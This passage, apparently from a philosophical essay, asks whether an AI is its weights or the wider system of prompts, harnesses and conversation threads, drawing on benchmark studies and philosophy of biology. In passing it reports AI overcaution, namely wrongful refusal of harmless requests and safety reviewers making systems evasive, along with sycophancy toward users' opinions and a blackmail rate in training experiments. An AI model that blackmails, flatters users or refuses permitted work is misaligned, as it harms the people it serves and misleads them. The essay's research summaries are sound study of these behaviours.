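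Training on documents about Claude's values and on stories about admirable AIs helped too, reducing the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results from a similar but less successful method, which trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations like those described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The kind of document made little difference on more realistic tests of chatting and using tools. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be correct for the conditions tested.

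Anthropic has also been cautious about its progress. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anyone who says that a model is honest or kind because its developer trained it to be should therefore specify the contexts in which it has been tested.

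### A disposition to take on characters

Someone who thinks that character belongs to the weights can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that the weights have an intrinsic disposition to take on different characters under different prompts, rather than any one intrinsic character. Philosophers call this a higher-order disposition, because it is a disposition to gain another disposition. For example, iron is disposed to become magnetic when it is stroked with a magnet, and once it is magnetic, it is disposed to attract pins.

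The experiment with Ducky supports this reply. Two sets of weights that behaved alike without a prompt took on quite different characters with one, so we can learn something about particular weights from the higher-order disposition that we can't learn from their default behavior. The disposition was also fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues trained the models to show a similar first habit that the documents did not describe, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second habit appeared in at most 10 percent of replies. The team could also remove the disposition by changing the weights. After they trained a model to unlearn the second habit, later training on the first no longer brought it out.

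But the comparison with iron fits training better than prompting. Stroking changes the iron internally, as fine-tuning changes the weights. A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If the weights really gain a disposition to discourage friendships when the operator adds the rubber-duck prompt, they gain it without any intrinsic change, so the new disposition is extrinsic. The defender can avoid this conclusion by saying that the weights gain nothing, and were always disposed to discourage friendships when given that prompt and a suitable question. That claim is sound, but it counts the prompt as part of the stimulus, so the disposition it describes is no longer higher-order.

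McKitrick says that Shoemaker's key has both an intrinsic power and an extrinsic one, and the same answer applies here. The weights can have an intrinsic disposition to become Ducky when prompted. A particular copy also has an extrinsic disposition to discourage its users' friendships, but only as long as the operator keeps the prompt. A parent deciding whether a child should use the science tutor tonight needs to know about the extrinsic disposition.

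The intrinsic disposition may worry a developer more than the extrinsic one. If Grok's weights made it more likely than other models to produce hateful text under those three instructions, that was already true before the July 7 update, and deleting the instructions would not have changed it.

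## Tools, memory and the agent harness

A system prompt affects what a model writes, and a harness can also act on that text. A chat service with no harness can only tell the user who lost her key how to pick her lock, or recommend a locksmith. With a harness, a system with the same weights might look up the make of the lock, check which locksmiths are open and message one of them. People call such a system an agent, and many papers call the harness a scaffold.

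### What a harness adds

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as a set of procedures that run a model in a loop. Let *sₜ* be everything the system has stored at step *t*, including the conversation, files, any plan and the remaining budget. In slightly simplified form, each step is

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | cₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

The procedure *C* selects the text that the network receives, such as instructions, tool descriptions and parts of the history. The model then writes *aₜ* with a probability given by *π*. If *aₜ* is a request to use a tool, the procedure *U* carries it out and stores the result. After each step, another procedure checks whether to stop.

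The weights affect this loop only through *π*. At step 50 they hold no record of step 3, so the model can take that step into account only if *C* includes it in the text. The harness also limits effort, and may do so by allowing an hour or a fixed number of steps, or by sending the model a setting that controls how long it reasons before it acts.

### Showing a disposition or supplying one

A tool can reveal a tendency that a model has already learned, or it can supply the result itself. A search tool can do both. It reveals the model's learned tendency to request searches, but if a user asks which locksmiths are open, the search engine supplies the opening hours, and any model that sent the same query would get them.

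A tester can find out how much the harness contributes by keeping it fixed and changing the weights. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using a test in which agents collect trade records from a simulated data service that often fails. In the original harness, ordinary software repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted the same data in all five runs. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8, so the scores mostly reflected the harness rather than the models.

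When the team left these decisions to the models, their scores on the same task diverged. On a scale from 0 to 1, four models still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. Even this stripped-down harness affected the results, because each model now had to write out the whole set of records itself. Llama had collected about 83 percent of the records in a version where software handled the pages, so its score of 0 partly reflects trouble writing out the data.

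A harness can also change how a system tends to work without supplying any answers. Wang and colleagues built one whose parts they could switch off separately, and tested it on medical tasks. One part kept a written plan and showed it to the model at every step. Without the plan, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave up much sooner on browser tasks such as resolving insurance denials. Its median number of steps fell from 176.5 to 63, and its average score from 0.18 to about zero. Removing the plan did not clearly change a Qwen model's score on the same tasks.

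Another part of the harness summarized old history when the text grew too long. When the team switched it off, the history overflowed the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs, and Qwen's score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. The system had run out of room, so the low score is weak evidence of how well Qwen can use a browser.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users can easily mistake a change in the harness for a change in the model. In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic confirmed that the API, its direct interface for software, and the inference layer, which runs the network, were unaffected. The faults described in the 2025 postmortem, by contrast, were in the servers.

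The table applies the earlier test for a behavior that disappears.

| Change | In effect | Models | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The surroundings changed |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The weights never had the memory; for the session as a whole, something like a fink |
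| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Possibly a mask |

Claude Code sends the API a setting for how much effort the model should put into reasoning. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back with a command, but most kept the default and found Claude Code less intelligent. The weights had not lost the disposition to reason at length, since the models still did so when the setting was high.

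Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the software instead cleared all reasoning except the latest block with every request for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. It became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

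These failures don't show that the weights had lost a tendency to use reasoning placed in front of them, because the network never received the missing text. The weights had also never held the memory of a particular session, which the harness supplied. If the disposition to remember belongs instead to the whole session, including its stored history, the bug resembles a fink, because asking Claude why it had made an edit an hour earlier caused the software to remove the reasoning that contained the answer. This fink was part of the session's own software, so on Handfield's view the faulty session was not disposed to remember at all.

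### Was the length instruction a mask?

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. It tended to write much more than its predecessor, which according to Anthropic made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

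It is reasonable to call the instruction a mask on Opus 4.7's verbosity, because it did not change the weights and long replies presumably returned once it was removed, although Anthropic gives no figures for length. But unlike an output filter, the instruction changed what the network wrote. We can therefore also say that Opus 4.7 is disposed to write at length without the instruction and briefly with it, and that nothing was masked. "Mask" fits best if the claim is that Opus 4.7 writes at length unless something stops it.

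The line did more than remove padding, since cutting useless words should not have lowered the score. The less verbose Opus 4.6 lost as much as Opus 4.7, so the drop is not specific to Opus 4.7's verbosity. Anthropic tried to change a tendency (how much the model writes) and also reduced an ability (how well it solves programming problems).

The three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use and tests. Nobody could have told from Claude Code's replies alone that the same models were performing normally through the API.

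### How much is the model and how much the harness

Several studies in 2026 tried to divide the credit for agents' success between model and harness. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by writing a change that passes hidden tests. The analysis treats the log-odds of success as a sum:

log-odds of success = model + harness + pairing − difficulty of the task

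The pairing term covers whatever the model and the harness don't explain separately. It may be positive because a harness suits one model especially well, but it also includes chance and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the harness. Bulut estimated how much each term varies between runs and reported each term's share of the total variance in ability.

Over all the runs, the model accounted for 53 percent, the harness for 38 percent and the pairing for 9 percent. This split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a model ran in only one harness and no other model used that harness, their effects can't be separated. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. The shares were then 81 percent for the model, 14 percent for the harness and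 5 percent for the pairing. Because these runs covered only ten models and ten harnesses, the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 93 percent, and the harness's from 2 to 39 percent.

A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, produced a similar but more precise result. Its 143 runs covered 89 command-line tasks, usually with five attempts at each, and far more of the models had run in several harnesses. The shares were 88, 8 and 4 percent.

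Even a small pairing term can matter to someone choosing a harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best SWE-bench result in one company's harness, where it solved 53 percent of the problems. GPT-4o solved only 26 percent in that harness, compared with 38 to 39 percent in two others. But such cases were not typical. The average of a model's other runs predicted its score in a harness where it had not yet run with an error of 7.2 percentage points. Bulut's full analysis, which also used the harness, was off by 7.4.

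These runs came from teams that chose their own models and harnesses, so a harness may have scored well partly because teams ran good models in it. Controlled experiments avoid this problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on the same 642 programming tasks. One harness offered a single command-line tool and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The others added separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6 to 96.6 percent of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 96.0 to 97.7 percent. Inkling, a weaker model, varied more, from 84.1 to 91.6 percent.

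Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, three times on each of 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance in scores, the harness for 12 percent, the particular pairing of model and harness for 12 percent, and run-to-run variation for 18 percent. No harness was best for every model and task.

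In tests of clinical calculation and of searching long patient histories, the harnesses usually differed more in how often the system delivered an answer than in how good the answers were. A single model's answer rate varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses, but its average score on questions it answered in every harness usually varied by only 0.02 to 0.06. With one harness, a Qwen model ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs. Much of the apparent difference in medical ability therefore comes from whether the system finishes.

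### Why the studies disagree

The figures published by Dan and colleagues and by Bulut differ more than their findings do, because they are shares of different totals. Dan and colleagues report that the model explains 2.7 percent of the variance and the harness 0.3 percent. They analyzed whether each single attempt succeeded, so their total also includes differences between tasks, at 32 percent, and variation that none of these factors explains, at 65 percent. Bulut's shares leave out both the tasks and most of the chance in single attempts. The table rescales the two controlled experiments so that the model, the harness and their pairing add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding.

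| Data | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, all SWE-bench runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, well-connected SWE-bench runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Dan and colleagues, rescaled | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, rescaled | 71% | 15% | 15% |

The measurement scales differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, wherever models and harnesses were properly mixed, the model accounted for about 70 to 90 percent.

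The remaining differences partly reflect which models and tasks the researchers chose. The SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026 and solved from under 1 to 79 percent of the problems, so the choice of model was almost certain to matter. In the medical study, the harness alone accounted for 25 percent of the variance on tasks where agents had to search patient histories too long for the network to read at once, as expected, since the harness controls what the network sees.

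In one comparison, the harness accounted for more of the variance in scores than the model did. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, in the four harnesses that come with the test. Changing only the harness moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they used only 15 tasks for each combination, so chance could have produced differences of about that size. A share of variance also doesn't measure how far an ability is intrinsic to the weights.

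Researchers also differ on what they count as part of the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) includes reasoning effort, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two models. By that rule, Anthropic replaced one model with another when it lowered Claude Code's default effort, though Anthropic describes this as a change to the product.

Hardy and colleagues also asked a different question, namely whether two harnesses would rank the same models in the same order. Let *V* stand for variance and *n* for the number of tasks. Their measure of agreement between harnesses is

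ρ = (V_model + V_model×task / n) / (V_model + V_model×task / n + V_model×harness + V_rest / n)

The numerator contains differences between models that would appear in any harness. The denominator adds differences that depend on the harness and leftover variation. A value near 1 means that the harnesses would rank the models alike. A harness that helps every model equally has no effect on this measure, however much of the variance it accounts for. But if the models are close in ability, even a small effect from pairing a particular model with a particular harness can reorder them.

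Across nine benchmarks, agreement ranged from 0.15 for a test of web browsing to 0.85 for a test of reproducing scientific results. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and the lower one could plausibly be anything from almost 0 to 0.58. The rankings of complete systems were reliable on all nine (0.94 to 0.99), but reliability for models apart from their harnesses ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most about 0.10, because more tasks in the same few harnesses can't show how the models would do in others.

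### Abilities and tendencies

All these studies measured abilities. A single success is good evidence that a system *can* fix a certain bug, but to learn whether it *tends* to flatter people, we have to count how often it does so when it could do otherwise. These studies' results may therefore be a poor guide to tendencies such as refusing or flattering. Dan and colleagues' data provide slight evidence of this. Kimi K3's success rate hardly depended on the harness, but it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another.

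Gringras (2026) tested tendencies more directly in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registering most hypotheses and methods in advance. Six models answered questions from four sets. One set tests for social bias, another for common misconceptions, and a third for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The fourth mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. Each model answered without a harness and in three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored replies.

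One harness, called ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. Another had a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results.

Overall, 75.9 percent of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. ReAct's small effect is not very surprising, since the models used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs and otherwise answered in a single call. The harnesses were also simple and had no access to the web or real files, so the small effects may not carry over to products such as Claude Code.

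### How far the response format explains the drop

Map-reduce lowered accuracy most on the multiple-choice questions about misconceptions, from 83.5 to 64.2 percent. When the model split a question into parts, the copies that worked on the parts almost never received the answer options, and only the final step had the whole question again. Gringras therefore tested a version that gave every copy the options, using five of the models and 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. This recovered 91 percent of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, 63 percent for Mistral Large 2 and 40 percent for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4 Maverick. The new version also told the copies to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

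In a separate experiment that did not split the items, five models answered 220 matched items, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Without options, resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7 to 53.3 percent, avoidance of bias from 94.3 to 99.2 percent, and avoidance of misconceptions from 79.3 to 85.0 percent. General knowledge scores fell from 85.4 to 76.2 percent. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

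The change from multiple-choice to open questions can't alone explain why map-reduce made the scores much worse, because open questions about misconceptions got better scores. A more likely explanation, for most of the models, is that the copies answered parts of a question without information that the final step needed to choose between the options. If so, much of the drop reflects lost information rather than a weaker disposition to tell the truth.

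### Opposite effects on different models

The sycophancy results show most clearly why an average over models can mislead. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not side with the user's stated opinion. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because a different version of Gemini answered these questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
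| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce barely changed the overall figure, but it made Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. The effect of this harness on sycophancy therefore depends on the model.

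The cause may lie partly in the weights, because each model wrote its own sub-questions. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half the cases, and Llama's in about a quarter. Across the five models, 75 percent of the replies were sycophantic when the sub-questions mentioned these, compared with 60 percent when they didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the pattern doesn't prove that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

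The wording of a harness's hidden prompts can matter more than the number of times it runs the model. In a further experiment, all six models ran in four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. With mild instructions, accuracy on the bias questions stayed within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of direct answers. With instructions to review the answer aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. The models more often replied that the answer was unknown, even when the passage stated it. Adding a safety reviewer to a harness may therefore make the system more evasive.

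Refusals also changed under map-reduce. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1 percent of the harmless requests, down from 57.1 percent, while Llama 4 refused 83.2 percent of the harmful ones, down from 94.4 percent. The set contains three harmless requests for every harmful one, so a system that refuses fewer requests of both kinds can score as safer. Splitting up the lock question might also reduce refusals. A copy of the model that is asked only how the pins in a lock work has little reason to refuse, even if the same weights would refuse the original request. The model would still be disposed to refuse that request, but no copy would receive it until the explanation had been written.

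## Whether the weights alone are the AI

An operator can change how a language model behaves by editing its system prompt, sampling settings or harness, without touching the weights. It is natural to conclude that the AI is more than its weights. In steps, the argument is:

1. The AI is the thing that has the dispositions we meet when we use it.
2. Some of these dispositions depend on more than the weights.
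3. Therefore the AI is more than the weights.

This argument isn't valid as it stands. McKitrick's city stops being vulnerable when its government builds air defenses outside it. The city's vulnerability therefore depends on things outside the city, but it would be absurd to conclude that those things are part of the city.

The argument also needs the premise that an AI's dispositions are intrinsic to it. If two copies of a weights file can differ in whether they refuse the lock question, the disposition to refuse isn't intrinsic to the file. An AI that has this disposition intrinsically must therefore include something besides the file.

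Weights depend on architecture code in the sense that they do nothing without it, but this shows only that they need the code to manifest their dispositions, as sugar needs water to dissolve. Premise 2 requires a stronger kind of dependence, in which weights can gain or lose a disposition without changing. The evidence for this is that one copy of a weights file may refuse a request as deployed, while an identical copy deployed by another company doesn't.

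### Ways to resist the conclusion

If McKitrick is right about extrinsic dispositions, we can reject the added premise. We can then say that the weights in the first company's service are disposed to refuse the lock question because of the prompt around them, and that the AI is still just the weights. We already talk about people this way. A comedian may be sure to get laughs in Glasgow and silence in London, where nobody knows the Glasgow references. The comedian's disposition to get laughs depends on the audience, even though the audience isn't part of the comedian.

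This reply answers the argument against the weights, but it gives no reason to think that they are the AI. Many things have extrinsic dispositions. The text of the system prompt, for example, is also disposed to cause refusals when someone runs suitable weights on it, and nobody thinks that the prompt is the AI.

Someone who agrees with Lewis that duplicates are always disposed alike has to accept the added premise, and then has two options. One is to enlarge the bearer until it contains everything that the disposition depends on, but it is hard to know where to stop. A refusal may depend on the prompt, the code and the sampler, and when two tokens are nearly tied, it may even depend on which other requests the server is processing. A bearer that included all of this would include other people's requests. We could exclude them by considering only dispositions that persist whatever the traffic,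 but Lewis's principle doesn't require this.

The other option is to restate the disposition so that it mentions the prompt. Every copy of the weights then has the restated disposition, so premise 2 is false of it. Users then have to describe what they interact with in a more complicated way, which seems acceptable.

Premise 1 is also open to doubt. When a filter replaces a reply with a stock apology, the user encounters a tendency to apologize, but few people would say that the AI is apologizing. Restricting the premise to dispositions that belong to the AI, and not to its equipment, would make the argument circular, because we would need to know what counts as part of the AI before we could use the argument to determine it.

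The argument therefore fails to settle whether the AI is its weights alone or something more. Either conclusion needs an independent reason for drawing the AI's boundary in a particular place.

### Genes and other causes

The best reason for counting the weights alone as the AI is that they account for the differences between models. Suppose a company runs twenty models of the same design on the same servers, with the same code and no system prompt. One writes good poetry, another refuses too much, and a third invents references. Little besides the weights differs between these models. Nearly all the effects of training are also stored in the weights. Someone who holds this view can agree that the code and chips are necessary but treat them as background conditions, as we treat oxygen when we say that a dropped cigarette caused a fire.

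Biologists and philosophers have long argued about whether genes deserve similar treatment. Geneticists explain traits by citing genes, although the rest of the cell is just as necessary. Supporters of developmental systems theory, such as Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, object that an organism also inherits cell structures and chemical gradients, and they deny that only genes carry information. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, calls this objection the causal parity thesis.

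Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, answers it by separating causes that actually vary from those that merely could. *X* is an actual difference maker for *Y* in a population if it meets four conditions:

- *X* causes *Y*.
- *Y* varies among the members of the population.
- *X* still causes *Y* across at least some of the other variation found there.
- Giving some members a value of *X* that another member already has would change the values of *Y*.

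In bacteria, differences in DNA cause differences in which RNA molecules a cell produces. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA is equally necessary, but it doesn't vary in the relevant way, so it is only a potential difference maker.

In the company with twenty models, the weights are an actual difference maker and the code is not. But this depends on which population we choose. In the lock case, both services have the same weights, so only the system prompt can be an actual difference maker. Weber describes a similar problem for genes. Immature red blood cells make only one protein, hemoglobin, so variation in their genes explains no variation in what they make. Yet biologists describe the role of genes in these cells just as they do elsewhere. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters on the grounds that he allows several ways of choosing the population.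 Being able to choose helps a biologist with a particular question, but it can't identify the AI unless what counts as the AI changes with the population we choose.

### How specific a cause the weights are

Waters also appeals to specificity, which doesn't require actual variation. Weber quotes a definition from Woodward's *Causation in biology* (2010), which says that a cause is specific to the extent that its many possible states map onto many possible states of the effect. Each state of the cause should lead to only one state of the effect, and not too many states of the cause should lead to the same effect. A radio's tuning dial is more specific than its on-off switch, because turning the dial selects among many stations. The idea comes from Lewis, who called it influence.

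Measured in bits, the weights contain far more information than a prompt. A file of 8 billion weights with 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits, while a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, each chosen from a list of 131,072, contains only 17,000. The prompt therefore can't specify separately how a model should answer millions of different questions, whereas the weights affect all those answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the weights' advantage, because many different files behave alike. For example, an engineer can swap two units in a layer, together with all their connections, and get a different file that performs the same calculation.

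For a single reply, the prompt can be just as specific as the weights. An operator can get almost any short reply from a capable model, without changing its weights, by telling it to repeat a given sentence. Weber gives a similar counterexample from cell biology. Transfer RNA molecules match each piece of a genetic message to a building block of the protein. We could in principle make many different proteins from one message by changing which building block each molecule carries. Specificity alone therefore doesn't distinguish genes from transfer RNA.

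Weber's solution is to count only "biologically normal" changes, meaning those that natural processes such as mutation could produce and that the organism or cell would survive. Genes often change in these ways, but a wholesale change to transfer RNA would normally be fatal. A similar rule for language models would count only changes that developers and operators ordinarily make and that leave the system working. It would separate the weights from much of the architecture code, since replacing a network's activation function usually ruins the network, but not from the system prompt, which operators often rewrite. The rule also assumes we already know what has to survive the change, which for an AI is the question at issue.

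How specific the weights are also depends on the effect we want to explain. If we ask only whether a service refuses the lock question, a filter with an on-off switch can determine which of the two outcomes occurs. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses specificity to separate causes that shape a result in detail from those that merely permit it, such as a protein that triggers the growth of a whole body part. The filter only permits or blocks an answer, while the weights help determine what it would contain.

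Farrell raises a broader difficulty in *Causal selection in context*. DNA is a highly specific cause of RNA, which is one step away, but biologists often want to explain traits many steps away, such as adult body size. Farrell argues that for these distant effects they sometimes cite genes even though the genes aren't specific causes, and sometimes cite specific causes other than genes. Similarly, a model's weights are close to its next-token probabilities but much further from the character a user meets after an hour of conversation, which also reflects thousands of sampled tokens, tool results and the user's own replies.

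Attempts to measure specificity in biology haven't settled the matter either. According to Weber, one such attempt shows that the result depends strongly on how probable we assume each state of the cause to be. When the measurement included only actual variation in developing organisms, DNA was not significantly more specific than splicing, the process in which cells cut and rejoin RNA.

### Whether the most specific cause is the AI

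Even if the weights are the most specific cause of most of what a language model does, it doesn't follow that they are the AI. The holes in a player piano's paper roll determine which notes it plays. If we put a hundred rolls through one piano, the choice of roll explains why we hear a waltz rather than a march. But the piano, not the roll, is loud and out of tune. Similarly, a tiger hunts and its genes do not, even though they may be the most specific cause of its proteins.

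Waters asks which causes to cite when we explain why things differ. That is a separate question from which thing has the resulting properties, and he doesn't claim that an organism is its genes. Farrell doubts that specificity explains even why biologists prefer genetic explanations. On her account, genetics succeeded for various historical reasons, and philosophers then found specificity in its successful explanations because those were the examples they examined.

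The piano does suggest a sense in which people can reasonably identify an AI with its weights. When two pianos play from copies of the same roll, we say they are playing the same piece. Names such as "GPT-5.2" and "Claude Opus 4.7" also usually refer to something that can run in many places at once. Comparing weights is a good first step in checking whether two hosts serve the same model. So the weights are a good standard for whether two systems run the same *model*, at least among models that share code. But they are a much worse answer to the question of what is replying when someone asks about a lock, because a file doesn't reply to anything.

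### The comparison with a brain

Someone who thinks the weights alone are the AI might say that they are more like a brain than a piano roll. A brain can't speak without a mouth or learn French without a teacher. Yet many people think that if surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, she would wake up in that body. If a person can be her brain even though it needs a body and surroundings, then perhaps an AI can be its weights even though they need code, prompts and tools.

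The comparison helps counter the idea that every necessary part must belong to the AI. It also suggests that we shouldn't overstate how much a system prompt changes. An employee whose manager forbids her to give security advice will recommend a locksmith instead, but she is still the same person with the same brain.

But a weights file corresponds to only part of a living brain. A brain carries out its own operations, whereas the file needs code and a chip to carry them out. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a network's lasting weights from its activations, the temporary values computed as it processes a text. They argue that language models represent the world, and they hypothesize that the activations do the representing. A file on a disk has no activations, so it is more like a complete map of a brain's connections than a brain at work.

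A brain changes as its owner talks and listens, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. The text and the activations record what has happened. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* therefore compares the weights to the structure of a person's brain and the conversation to everything the person has ever sensed. On this comparison, the weights without a conversation are like a brain that has never sensed anything.

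An experiment in *Where is the Mind?* shows that temporary values can change a language model's answers even when the weights and the text stay the same. While a model runs, the server caches some of its activations for earlier tokens. The researchers loaded a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, then altered some of the cached values for its past replies. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered version answered "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one answered "language model" every time. This was a preliminary test of one model, and it required deliberate tampering. In ordinary use, the weights, the code and the text determine the cached values almost completely.

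Copying causes another problem for comparing the weights to a brain. After a brain transplant, the patient could be in only one place. *The Artificial Self* points out that people have a physical boundary and usually a single stream of experience, whereas someone can copy an AI, pause it or return it to an earlier state. If a company copies a weights file to a thousand servers, it makes no sense to ask which server the AI went to. A running network is a better match for a brain, and several philosophers have tried to locate the AI in the running network.

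### Chalmers's conversation threads

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?*, he wants whatever we identify as our conversation partner to meet five conditions:

- It processes what we write and produces the replies.
- It lasts through the conversation.
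- Its apparent beliefs and desires are coherent.
- It has the beliefs and desires that it appears to have.
- It is a single, unified system.

Chalmers calls these "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" because he means only that we can interpret the behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment.

He rejects the model as a candidate for three reasons. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation as a conversation partner does, and it behaves too differently in different settings to have one coherent set of beliefs. A particular piece of hardware isn't a suitable candidate either, because one server handles many conversations at once, and a service may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in different states.

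Chalmers therefore defines a *thread* as a series of running instances of a model, each the successor of the one before. One instance is the successor of another if the service passes it the other's conversation history as context. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of a thread to an online shopping cart, which suggests that something so scattered can still be real. The cart may run on machines around the world, but we still put things into it and find them there later.

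Changing the system prompt or adding a tool mid-conversation leaves the thread intact, because the history continues. Copying the weights file creates no new thread until someone starts a conversation with the copy. Copying a conversation is a harder case. If a user goes back to an earlier message and continues in two different ways, the first instance in each branch is a successor of the same earlier instance, so one conversation partner seems to have become two.

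The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no such partner exists and calls the impression of one the "persisting interlocutor illusion". He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. A full transcript of the last appointment would not make the new doctor the same person as the old one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the new doctor has a different brain and a different past, while the next instance of a language model has the same weights and receives the same history. For a closer comparison, the new doctor would need the same past experience and a brain in exactly the same state as the old doctor's. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the weights staying the same, and Chalmers allows them to change within a thread.

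In a review of Chalmers's paper, Congdon uses such changes against him. Some products route each message to one of several models. We could go further and have GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet write alternate tokens of a single reply. Congdon hasn't tried this but expects the text would still make sense. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens, each produced by certain weights and the text before it. He also cites models that send each token to different experts. That example is weaker, because the attention layers in these models are the same for every token, and all the experts add to the same set of intermediate values.

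Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse all of a model's quasi-beliefs. If the same thread continues after the instruction, it may last through the conversation, but it doesn't have one coherent set of beliefs. This objection seems right, and it shows that Chalmers's conditions can conflict. Congdon also complains that much of the paper would apply equally to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. This is less damaging, because a theory of which thing we are talking to doesn't also have to settle whether that thing is intelligent.

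### The running instance

*Where is the Mind?* argues that the conversation partner is the *virtual instance*, one model running through one conversation on whatever hardware the service uses, so a change of model should end the partner's existence. Its reason is that later steps in the calculation draw on far more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens can use 64,000 links to them (8 per token in each of 80 layers), each carrying 128 numbers.

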